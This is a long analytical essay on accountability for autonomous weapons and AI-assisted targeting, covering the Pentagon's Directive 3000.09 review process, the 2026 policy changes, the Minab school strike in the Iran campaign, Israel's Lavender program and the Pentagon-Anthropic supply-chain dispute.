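Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, which begins roughly when engineers have finished the preliminary design. They are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. A working group of lawyers, testers, policy staff and military planners supports these officials.

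At the first review, officials verify that the design allows for human judgment, that the targeting logic and intended use account for risks to non-targets, that test plans exist, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. At the second, they examine the results of realistic tests, operator training and a full legal review. Testers must also have shown that programmers can correct unintended behaviour quickly. If the Navy later changes the algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets so much that the weapon "substantially" differs from the approved one, the weapon needs both approvals again. The directive gives no measure of a substantial difference.

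Four kinds of weapon do not need these approvals:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the military intends them to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms, or bases with people in them, by engaging materiel targets in fast or massed attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that engage materiel targets to defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel targets.

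Exempt weapons still have to meet the human-judgment standard and pass legal review and testing. The exemption spares them only the senior officials.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four senior reviewers may ask the deputy defense secretary to waive the senior review. A waiver would not remove the duties to test the weapon and review its legality, because those appear elsewhere in the directive. The directive sets no time limit on waivers, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of each one.

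### One vessel in two versions

Suppose the Navy proposes a new armed uncrewed surface vessel, about 40 metres long, in two versions. The escort version sails beside a destroyer and shoots down incoming missiles and drones, while an operator aboard the destroyer watches and can stop any engagement. The patrol version carries anti-ship missiles into a defined area for 72 hours and attacks any boat of a listed enemy class. This version is designed to keep working if it loses its radio link.

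The directive includes a flowchart of yes-or-no questions to determine whether a weapon needs senior review. The table applies these questions to both versions, assuming that neither is covered by an earlier approval.

| Test | Escort version | Patrol version |
|---|---|---|
| Does an operator select each target or specific group? | No, the software selects incoming missiles and drones | No, an enemy class is not a specific group |
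| Can an operator supervise and stop it? | Yes, from the destroyer | Only while the link works |
| Does it defend a ship, base or uncrewed craft against materiel targets? | Yes, it defends a crewed destroyer against fast attacks | No, it hunts boats |
| Is its force only non-lethal and non-kinetic? | No | No |
| Result | Exempt from senior review | Needs both senior approvals |

For the escort version, somebody must document the exemption before development and again before fielding. The directive does not name the official who decides whether a weapon is exempt, and the working group advises on this only when a service or agency asks. The Navy could therefore decide that its own vessel is exempt, and the three senior officials might never see it.

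For the patrol version, the Navy must submit the design to the under secretary for policy. The reviewers would need to know, for example, what the vessel does if its 72 hours run out during an attack and how it distinguishes a missile boat from a trawler. After the tests, they would want evidence that trained crews understand the vessel's limits. If the Navy then wanted to move the vessel from open ocean to a crowded strait, it could well need another round of approvals.

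A small change in the orders can exempt the patrol version from senior review. If an officer picks four boats from a reconnaissance image and the Navy intends the vessel to attack only targets preselected in this way, the vessel is semi-autonomous and therefore exempt, although its missiles are just as lethal. The exemptions depend on who selects the target, regardless of how much harm a mistake would do.

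The exemption for defending uncrewed craft is also unclear about crewed attackers. Unlike the exemption for crewed ships, it is not limited to fast or massed attacks. Suppose the escort vessel is alone when a boat with six people aboard approaches, apparently to seize it. The escort's gun may fire under the exemption only if a crewed boat counts as a materiel target. The directive does not discuss crewed targets, and it refers readers to a military dictionary for the meaning of "materiel".

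The directive clearly bars commanders from using or modifying an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions, such as using the escort version as a hunter, unless the senior officials have approved that use.

### What happens after a failure

The directive has no clause on investigating a failure or punishing anyone for it. Suppose the patrol version sinks a fishing boat. If the commander sent the vessel outside the conditions of its approval, she broke the directive and would be fairly easy to discipline. If she kept within them, an investigator would have to examine earlier decisions by the officials who judged the risk to non-targets acceptable, the Navy secretary's office that certified the training, and the testers. Their records would show who decided what, but the directive sets no consequence for a poor decision, and an official who honestly relied on tests that looked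 sound has committed no crime.

The closest thing to a general rule is an ethical principle that the department adopted in 2020, under which its personnel remain "responsible for the development, deployment, and use of AI capabilities". The principle does not divide that responsibility among the people involved. Joint targeting doctrine, which is separate from the approval of weapons, covers who approves a particular strike.

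The Pentagon has been more specific about computer code. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 keeps developers fully accountable for the security and functionality of code they generate with AI.

Outsiders know little about how the senior review works in practice. Until the end of 2029, the Pentagon must send Congress's defence committees a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, but the Congressional Research Service wrote in March 2026 that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had developed any. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July, interprets the directive to mean that the military does not currently authorise offensive, fully autonomous weapons. The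 directive's text alone cannot support that conclusion, because it permits any lawful weapon that passes the review. Just Security also mentions Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, as work that might eventually produce a fully autonomous weapon.

### New policy in 2026

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent senior commanders an AI strategy under the name Department of War (2026), which the Defense Department has used as a secondary name since September 2025. Defense One (2026) reported that the strategy requires contracts for AI services to include "any lawful use" wording, which presumably stops a supplier from forbidding lawful uses. This issue became public in February, when the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic disagreed over the use of Anthropic's model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons.

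The strategy's "Responsible AI" section promises "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism" and rejects models with ideological "tuning". Under Directive 3000.09, reviewers must check AI weapons against an older Responsible AI strategy, and it is unclear how much weight that older strategy still has.

On 5 June a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the defence secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, explains that this put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon had published no revision by late September, and it is uncertain whether it has issued one since. The law gives the Pentagon 30 days to notify the defence committees in Congress of any change and explain its reasons.

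CSIS also says the memorandum places accountability at every level of command. If the new directive only repeats that, it will not help much with the fishing boat case, which is difficult because people at several levels each made a small contribution.

On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence act that would set firmer rules. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the existing review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer remove it by rewriting its own directive. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and makes it more specific by requiring that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. The weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon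 would have to maintain a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Those records would be very useful to someone investigating the loss of the fishing boat.

Most of this text came from a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so its members evidently did not intend the rules to slow its use. Congress had not agreed on a final act by the autumn, and it is unclear whether the rules will survive.

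### New offices for uncrewed systems

In the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), a memo dated 29 June, Hegseth gave one official authority over the programmes for most uncrewed surface vessels, small drones, ground robots, counter-drone systems and the software for autonomy and swarming. The official has no authority over existing major acquisition programmes or a Navy vessel programme that the memo calls mUSV.

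For the hypothetical vessel, which is new, the portfolio manager would normally decide when the programme moves from one phase to the next. The manager also oversees operational testing, sets safety certification standards and can halt the fielding of any system as far as the law allows. This last power is a safeguard because the manager can stop a doubtful weapon without waiting for the senior reviewers. The manager has no authority over operations, so commanders remain responsible for how they use the vessel.

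The memo does not mention Directive 3000.09, and the senior review presumably still applies. But the memo involves reviewers more closely in the programmes they review. The portfolio manager reports to the deputy defense secretary, who can waive the review and who chairs a new executive board that directs the manager. Three of the four senior reviewers sit on the board. The fourth, the under secretary for policy, is not a listed member, though the deputy may add others. The acquisition under secretary, whose approval the patrol version needs before fielding, must "support" the manager in acquisition matters. Officials can help run a programme and still judge it honestly, but they may find it harder to refuse approval when the memo tells every part of the department that "speed of execution is paramount".

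On 30 September Hegseth announced a larger change, an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. According to *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the military has 11 combatant commands and last created one in 2019. Preparations are called Project Agincourt. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November under which the Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and the command is to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027.

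Accounts differ on whether this needs an act of Congress. Vincent writes that it does, while the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* argues that the president can create the command under existing law. The article adds that the Senate would have to confirm the commander and that some of the budget and buying powers Hegseth described may need legislation. The project's leaders write in their memo that without new legislation the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

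Project Agincourt could affect approvals through the evidence it relies on. Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in an October letter that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems the military buys in quantity, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Under Directive 3000.09, operational use counts as fielding, even for a prototype, but competitions and exercises do not. So the Navy could test the patrol version in an exercise before its second approval, but would need that approval or a waiver before sending it into combat to gather evidence.

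### When delay counts as a risk

In a memo dated 28 September, Hegseth told officials who approve counter-drone equipment to treat delay as an operational risk, as Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reported. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* gives the details:

- Every obstacle to approval gets a responsible owner, a deadline and a route for taking the matter higher.
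- An official who refuses a request must give a signed explanation.
- If an approval authority has not answered within 30 days, the applicant must notify the secretary's office.
- Lawyers should review a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need.
- Where tests point to low or manageable risk, officials are to grant interim or conditional approvals.

A corrected copy of Hegseth's counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November, tells officials to record delays and refusals as a "risk of inaction", according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). It also drops a line about a lawyer helping to coordinate a "fielding review". The department has not explained why.

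The argument for faster approval is that delay can also get people killed. Drones have been flying over American bases without permission, and if one attacks while an application for a jammer is awaiting approval, the delay has contributed to the harm. Ordinary procedures rarely hold anyone responsible for such delays. They can also be wasteful, as when one service repeats a safety review that another has already done on the same equipment. CSIS argues more broadly that Russia is learning from every engagement in Ukraine while the United States deliberates. It proposes experimenting in training and exercises, which do not need the directive's fielding approval.

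The main objection to Hegseth's memo is that it makes refusal harder than approval. An official who refuses must sign an explanation and send it to the counter-drone task force, while the published summaries describe no similar duty for an official who approves. The memo is therefore stricter about who is responsible for delaying a weapon than Directive 3000.09 is about who is responsible for a defective one. Testers may also have fewer resources to find defects. The Senate draft would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

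The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a reprint of the department's announcement, states that the memo leaves the rules on operational use unchanged and does not authorise violations of law or compromises to public safety. The announcement does not explain how the memo relates to Directive 3000.09. The senior review probably would not apply in most cases anyway, because an operator-supervised weapon that shoots down drones over an occupied base is exempt. That makes legal review, safety review and testing more important, because they are the only checks on an exempt weapon before use, and officials now have to speed them up.

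Reusing another service's test data for identical equipment seems sensible. Ten days for review is much more worrying when a weapon's software is new, particularly near a civilian airport. The Patriot shootdowns offer some support to both sides. A careful review might have caught the overly broad criteria for classifying an aircraft as a missile. But the encrypted identification system performed poorly in Iraq after doing badly in many exercises before the war, so more time for review helps only if somebody has to act on the results.

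### The dispute over definitions

NSPM-11 also reopened the question of what the directive should cover. CSIS argues that the important decisions are moving into the software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs many weapons at once, although people still picture an autonomous weapon as a drone or missile. It would define an autonomous weapon as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether the agent is inside a munition or is software that commands one.

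A Just Security article argues that the existing definitions are basically sound but need clearer limits. In its example, a brigade launches a drone swarm against a specific formation of enemy tanks that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the swarm searches for them one by one, it is unclear whether it is still attacking the group that the operator selected. It is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would bear command responsibility for an unlawful strike.

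The same machine can also belong to different classes depending on how the military intends to use it. Just Security cites Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out whole missions by themselves, although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. If the military intends to use such a drone only with an operator making that decision, it is semi-autonomous and exempt. A change of settings and orders could make it autonomous, perhaps without any visible change to the drone. More precise definitions would not solve this problem unless somebody also checked how units were using the drones.

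The two proposals overlap more than their titles suggest, since the Just Security proposal would also have the directive address AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an attack. The CSIS proposal is too broad. Its formal definition is fairly narrow, but it also includes any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That could cover programs that sort intelligence reports or plan fuel deliveries, which would give the senior reviewers far more software than they could examine properly.

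Even so, the hypothetical vessel shows that the review process has a gap to close. Suppose the Navy buys 20 patrol vessels that fire only when they receive a target from a program aboard the destroyer, and the program chooses the targets. Each vessel looks semi-autonomous on its own because it waits for an instruction, and the program might not count as a weapon system at all because it applies no force. Together they select and attack boats without an operator's decision, which fits the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. But the senior review begins only when a service submits a system, and the Navy could treat the vessels as exempt without mentioning the program.

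## Who answers for a strike that software proposed

Staffs planning air and missile strikes already use a more limited version of the hypothetical destroyer's software, which chooses targets for other weapons. Their version finds and ranks targets, and people then approve them. When such a strike kills civilians, the commander who approved it is the obvious person to answer for it, but she relied on analysts, databases and a supplier whose work she could hardly check. One of the first strikes in the 2026 US campaign against Iran, which hit a primary school, shows this difficulty most clearly.

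### The targeting cycle

Targeting is the procedure that turns a commander's aims into particular strikes. Suppose a commander wants to keep an enemy's missile boats in port, and her staff is considering a warehouse that may hold their missiles. Armed forces divide the work differently, but the American sequence is roughly this:

| Step | What happens | Where software can enter | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
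| Objective | The commander decides what the strikes should achieve and sets limits on them | Comparing possible plans | The commander |
| Target development | Analysts establish what the warehouse is and nominate it as a target | Sorting images and reports, proposing and ranking targets | The intelligence staff who vouch for the identification |
| Legal and collateral-damage checks | Lawyers advise on whether the target is lawful, and specialists estimate the harm to civilians nearby | Modelling the blast, suggesting a smaller weapon | The specialist signs the estimate; the lawyer advises but does not approve |
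| Approval | A commander with authority over that kind of target accepts or rejects it | Presenting the file and the ranked list | That commander |
| Strike | Planners assign a weapon and a crew fires it | Matching weapons to targets, planning routes | The commander who gives the order; the crew answers for carrying it out |
| Assessment | Analysts establish what the weapon hit and whether to strike again | Comparing images from before and after | The intelligence staff |

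The commander approves the strike at the fourth step, but whether her decision is sound depends largely on the second. Specialists estimating collateral damage normally take the target's identity as given and count the civilians around it. If analysts have mistaken a clinic for the warehouse, the specialist may still be right that the blast will not reach the houses next door, and the lawyer may still be right that a missile store is a lawful target.

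The main American program in this cycle is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It combines more than 150 kinds of data for commanders and their staffs, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation. Officials told Bloomberg that the military now uses Maven from the first intelligence inputs to the later reviews, and that it cuts hours of work to minutes. According to Airwars, which monitors civilian casualties, the US military first publicly acknowledged using Maven's algorithms for particular strikes in February 2024, after it attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria.

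### Why rules on autonomous weapons may not apply

A strike on the warehouse could involve a lot of AI and still fall outside the rules on autonomous weapons. Under Directive 3000.09, a cruise missile is semi-autonomous if an officer has given it the coordinates of one building. Maven probably isn't a weapon system, since it applies no force. The senior officials who review autonomous weapons would have no reason to examine either, even if the software had found the warehouse, ranked it first and suggested the missile. The commander's approval keeps the strike outside those rules, even if she only glances at a list of fifty targets before giving it.

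The law on attacks still applies in full when software proposes a strike. Whoever plans or approves the strike must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. But that duty applies to each attack separately, and it doesn't require anyone to measure beforehand how often the software proposes the wrong building or how many of its errors the reviewers catch. The Pentagon's ethical principles on AI cover such software, but they are too general to make a particular office responsible for those measurements.

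Language models make this testing more important, because their output can read well even when it is wrong. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) cites reports that the military has put both xAI's chatbot Grok and Anthropic's model Claude inside Maven. It argues that this increases the risk of unlawful harm.

### What AI did in the Iran campaign

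The United States and Israel began their attack on Iran on 28 February 2026. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reported that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them.

The best-known figure comes from the Washington Post, which reported that US forces used Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI 무기 전장 확산 속 국제 규범 ‘난항’…11월 후속 논의*, in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, relays that report. The Decoder, a technology news site, similarly writes that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times describes a smaller role for Claude. Its account, reprinted in the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, says that Claude works with Maven but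 "does not directly create targets". These accounts might be compatible if Claude summarised and sorted intelligence that Maven or its users then used to draw up the targets, but nobody has published enough about the system to confirm this.

The figure covers targets the software identified, whether or not they were struck. US forces reportedly also struck more than 1,000 targets in those 24 hours. The similar totals do not show that the software proposed every building they hit, and some of those buildings had been on American lists for years.

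Admiral Brad Cooper, whose US Central Command ran the campaign, said that AI helped his staff process vast amounts of information but people made the final decision on what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. The Pentagon has since said of its AI in general that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the technology does not select or strike targets autonomously. No published evidence contradicts this, but their statements leave open how much checking each decision involved. After negotiations with Iran collapsed, staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. A single chain of reviewers working around the clock for three days would have had just over four minutes per target, though several teams working in parallel would have had longer.

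### The strike on the Minab school

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. Airwars later identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, according to Outlook India's *US Strike On Iran School In Minab*, drawing on Associated Press reporting. Iranian officials have put the death toll as high as 175. Bloomberg reported that two American Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the compound, though the Associated Press found that the number of munitions remained unsettled.

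The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. By 2017 it had its own walls and entrances, and a commercial satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The New York Times reported that targeting staff used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school. That is odd, because an image of that age would date from about 2019, when the football pitch was already there.

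Under the procedure, intelligence officers are expected to catch this by checking old targeting data from the Defense Intelligence Agency against newer images or data from the agency that handles satellite imagery. In March, officials could not explain why nobody had double-checked, according to The New York Times (2026). Imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the site, and confidence that it was military stayed high throughout. They were in much the same position as the Patriot crew in Iraq, whose check gave them only information that the computer had already used.

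#### Whether AI contributed

Later in March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that early speculation blaming AI for choosing the school was wrong. Bloomberg's investigation, based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, found that over-reliance on AI had contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. This seems at first to contradict Semafor. Some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information.

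The two accounts are fairly consistent if we separate the error from the failure to catch it. People misfiled the 2019 observations long before the campaign, so AI did not cause the original mistake. The uncorrected entry then went into Maven with many others, and the school was among the targets recommended for the first day. AI may have contributed at this stage by speeding up the work and giving reviewers the false impression that the data had already been checked.

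The public evidence does not show that an AI system chose the school, that Claude processed its file, or that a slower manual review would have saved the school. A manual review would have started from the same database, but an analyst with an hour to examine the site might well have opened a recent photograph. The Pentagon has not released its findings, so even the claim of over-reliance has so far come from officials speaking anonymously.

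#### A check that nobody had to make

Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the error. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for data quality, but said that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contracts set out.

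If this is right, some staff were relying on a check that Palantir had never agreed to make. A commander can prevent that fairly easily by ordering a named officer to confirm each target's identity against an image no older than a stated limit. Palantir has reportedly since modified Maven to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. This improvement makes such an order more necessary, because staff will now have more reason to assume that an unflagged target is safe to hit.

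Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No specialist from these teams reviewed the school, and the rules did not require a review. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel to the Pentagon's general counsel, told Bloomberg that haste is harder to excuse when forces plan targets in advance than when they discover them during a fight.

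#### Who has answered so far

The strongest case is against the United States as a state. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. A United Nations investigation found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike amounted to a war crime, because the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence".

An individual prosecution would be much harder. Staff who honestly believed that the school was a naval building did not intend to kill children. The investigators' phrase suggests something like recklessness, and lawyers disagree about whether that is enough for a war crime. Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, so commanders would be hard to prosecute for the same reason. The officials who cut the civilian-harm teams and set the pace of the campaign made an error more likely, but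 they are even less likely to be criminally liable. Congress or voters could hold those officials accountable, provided they learn what happened.

Fox News reported that on 13 March Hegseth announced a command investigation led by a general from outside Central Command. This is an administrative procedure, and Just Security explains that investigators who find signs of a war crime should immediately refer the matter to military criminal investigators. The findings reached Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. An official said the later delay was because the failures went back years and needed further examination. In October, Hegseth's advisers were telling staff that the report would come out after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The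 Pentagon's official position was that the investigation was still going on.

More than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth on 12 March what part Maven played, and the Pentagon declined to answer publicly while the investigation continued. President Trump first blamed Iran, without evidence, and said in July that nobody would ever be able to say what had happened. Under the House version of the annual defence act, the Armed Services Committee would receive the final report within 30 days of its completion, but that would not help much if the Pentagon kept the investigation formally open.

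### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

Joint targeting doctrine is the official guidance on how the US armed forces choose and approve what to attack. The Pentagon approved a new edition in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg reporters read the document, which is unclassified but not public, and described it in a June article that NDTV republished.

A new chapter on the future describes a move from humans initiating actions, as they do today, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". The chapter describes a possible future, so it does not contradict the Pentagon's claim that a human is always in the loop now.

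The same edition warns that forces must "exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and an appendix on earlier attempts to automate targeting cautions that automation does not replace human thinking. The doctrine acknowledges that AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. It also expects AI to improve accuracy, because AI could compare data from several sources to corroborate a target. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that an automatic comparison with public maps could flag anomalies for a person to examine. Such a check might have caught the Minab error, if the maps showed the school.

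Whatever tools they use, commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their area and for compliance with the law of war. This responsibility is clear enough while a commander approves each target. If AI starts the action and a person monitors it, nobody needs to sign the fourth step of the cycle for each building. The commander would then answer for the areas and kinds of target she had permitted, as the frigate's force commander did for automatic fire in the strait.

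The warning about over-reliance also needs more detail to be useful. An officer cannot tell from it how many targets she may approve in an hour or which sources she must consult herself. Experiments on automation bias suggest that a general reminder to be careful will not be enough, because people tend to check an aid less when it is usually right.

### Israel's target-generation software

The main controversy in Gaza is about software that marked people as well as buildings. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of a program called Lavender. The officers alleged that it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. They said the army approved its wide use after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found it right about 90 per cent of the time. By their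 account, officers then often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Another program, the Gospel, recommended buildings.

The Israeli military denied that it uses AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people forces may attack. It said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the requirements of international law and Israeli directives.

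These accounts conflict mainly over what the analysts did with the output. Records of how long they spent on each name and what else they consulted could settle much of the dispute. If the officers are right, and the 90 per cent figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants, though forces would not have attacked all of them. Somebody senior would then have accepted that error rate in advance, knowing roughly how many people it would wrongly mark. That person would bear more responsibility than the analyst who had 20 seconds to decide.

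No comparable decision has come to light at Minab, where reports describe a neglected record rather than an accepted error rate. Minab therefore looks more like an accident than a policy, but it is also harder to identify one person whose decision mattered most. Both militaries give their critics essentially the same answer, that humans verify the targets, but the school at Minab was hit even though humans had reviewed the target.

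### The supplier's share

Suppliers affect a strike through how they build the software, which is the issue in Palantir's argument over Minab. They sometimes also affect it through contracts that limit how the software is used, the subject of the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

Anthropic did not want the military to use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. In February 2026 the company refused Hegseth's demand to drop its limits, and in March the government declared it a supply chain risk, a label that normally applies to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The designation allows the government to bar contractors from using Anthropic's products in government work. The military nevertheless used Claude in the Iran war after its talks with Anthropic collapsed.

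Anthropic argues that its technology is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. In court, it also argued that the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about AI safety. The Pentagon argues that it cannot depend on software whose maker restricts military work. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes a CNBC interview on 20 November in which Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the company forbids uses such as battlefield management and weapons development. The restrictions he described are broader than the two that started the dispute.

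The courts have split. The government had used two different statutes, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains the results:

- In August a federal court in California struck down the designation under one statute, as both invalid under that law and unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements.
- In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other, by two votes to one. It rejected Anthropic's argument that the law required a finding of malicious intent.

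The second designation therefore remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the majority had stretched a law meant for hostile foreign actors to cover any government contractor, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul (*Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Michael said that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

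The Pentagon's worry about control is reasonable. A commander who builds a plan around a model needs to know that it will not refuse a task halfway through, and a company that can veto lawful uses gains a say in military decisions from outside the chain of command. But suppliers often know best where their products fail. In Simpson and Müller's bridge example, the engineer who marks the bridge for five tons is doing her job, and the driver who ignores the sign is responsible for the collapse. A supplier that sets a limit based on reliability is in a similar position to the engineer. A limit based on the supplier's view of what governments should do, such as the one on surveillance, has to be justified on other grounds.

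The appeals court's reasoning is also relevant to responsibility, although the judges were deciding a different question. They found it sufficient that Anthropic could influence the model's behaviour, having trained it and being able in theory to send updates. The government had by then abandoned its claim that the company could manipulate the military version after delivery. If a supplier does have lasting influence over a model, that is a reason to hold it partly responsible for the model's failures, because the responsibility-gap argument depends on makers losing control of what they make.

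Under the "any lawful use" terms that the Pentagon now wants in its contracts, the government decides what the software is for and should answer for that choice. The supplier should still be honest about error rates and known weaknesses, though the terms alone do not require it to disclose them. Anthropic's limits might not have made a difference at Minab, because they concerned weapons that attack without a human decision, and officers approved the school as a target.

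## Who commands an uncrewed naval vessel

In most navies a ship's captain answers for everything the ship does, including acts the captain neither ordered nor knew about, so the navy knows who is responsible before anything goes wrong. By contrast, the staff who approved the school at Minab as a target worked in several offices, and it is hard to pick one of them to answer for the strike. The person in charge of an uncrewed vessel is not aboard, and there may be no such person.

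### The captain's rule

Under US Navy regulations, the commanding officer's responsibility for the command is "absolute", and delegating authority does not reduce it. *The Culture of Command* (Pyle, 2019) calls this duty "responsibility of command" to distinguish it from command responsibility, the criminal doctrine on war crimes. The captain's duty is much broader, covering navigation and safety as well as crimes, and the Navy can enforce it by removing a captain for "loss of confidence". Pyle, a Navy lawyer, traces the rule to captains who had their orders but could not consult anyone once at sea.

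Her main case is the destroyer USS Fitzgerald. Early on 17 June 2017 it was crossing shipping lanes near Japan while its captain slept. The officer of the deck, who was in charge of navigation, and a junior officer were watching three approaching vessels, and the collision regulations required the Fitzgerald to keep clear of all three. The two officers discussed one of them, the ACX Crystal, and decided not to turn, partly because they had misidentified it. They saw the danger about a minute before the collision, which killed seven sailors. The officer of the deck had not sounded the danger signal or called the captain, although Navy procedure required that call.

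The Navy removed the captain and the commanders at three levels above him. It also charged him with crimes including dereliction of duty and negligent homicide, but later dismissed all the charges for reasons unrelated to their substance. Pyle notes that the Navy has had little success in prosecuting captains for what their subordinates did. It can remove a captain much more easily. In February 2025, the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman collided with a merchant ship near Port Said, and the Navy relieved its captain the same month. Investigators found that the bridge team could have avoided the collision.

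Pyle then replaces the officer of the deck with an automated navigation system. The captain leaves it on, as regulations allow in her example, and goes to bed. The system misidentifies the Crystal and holds course. Pyle argues that the captain should answer for this just as he would for the officer. She reasons that software stays within preset limits, while people get distracted and break rules, so a captain who relies on software takes a more predictable risk.

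This captain would be hard to convict of a crime, because he was asleep and did not know that his software had misread a ship's lights. The US military can treat a killing through simple negligence as a crime, which civilian courts generally do not, but military courts have been reluctant to extend that liability to superiors. Pyle cites a case in which a driver's negligence killed six soldiers. An Army review board overturned the senior passenger's conviction because a superior was guilty only if he knew that the driver was being criminally negligent.

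She also accepts limits on the captain's responsibility. A commander whose superiors made him use a system against his advice may bear less responsibility or share it with them. Commanders should not be liable for predictable mistakes within the risks society has accepted. When a navy knowingly accepts an error rate, as with the frigate's classifier, responsibility moves from the captain to the officials who accepted it.

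The argument from predictability is the weakest part of the paper. A program can respond consistently and still surprise a captain who does not know how it handles an unusual pattern of lights. The captain trains his officers, chooses who stands watch and can see who is tired, but he has no such influence over software that a supplier trained. It's fair to blame him for relying on the system in crowded waters, but much less so for a flaw he had no way to find. Pyle's captain is also still on board, so a better system could wake him.

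### Whether an uncrewed vessel can be a warship

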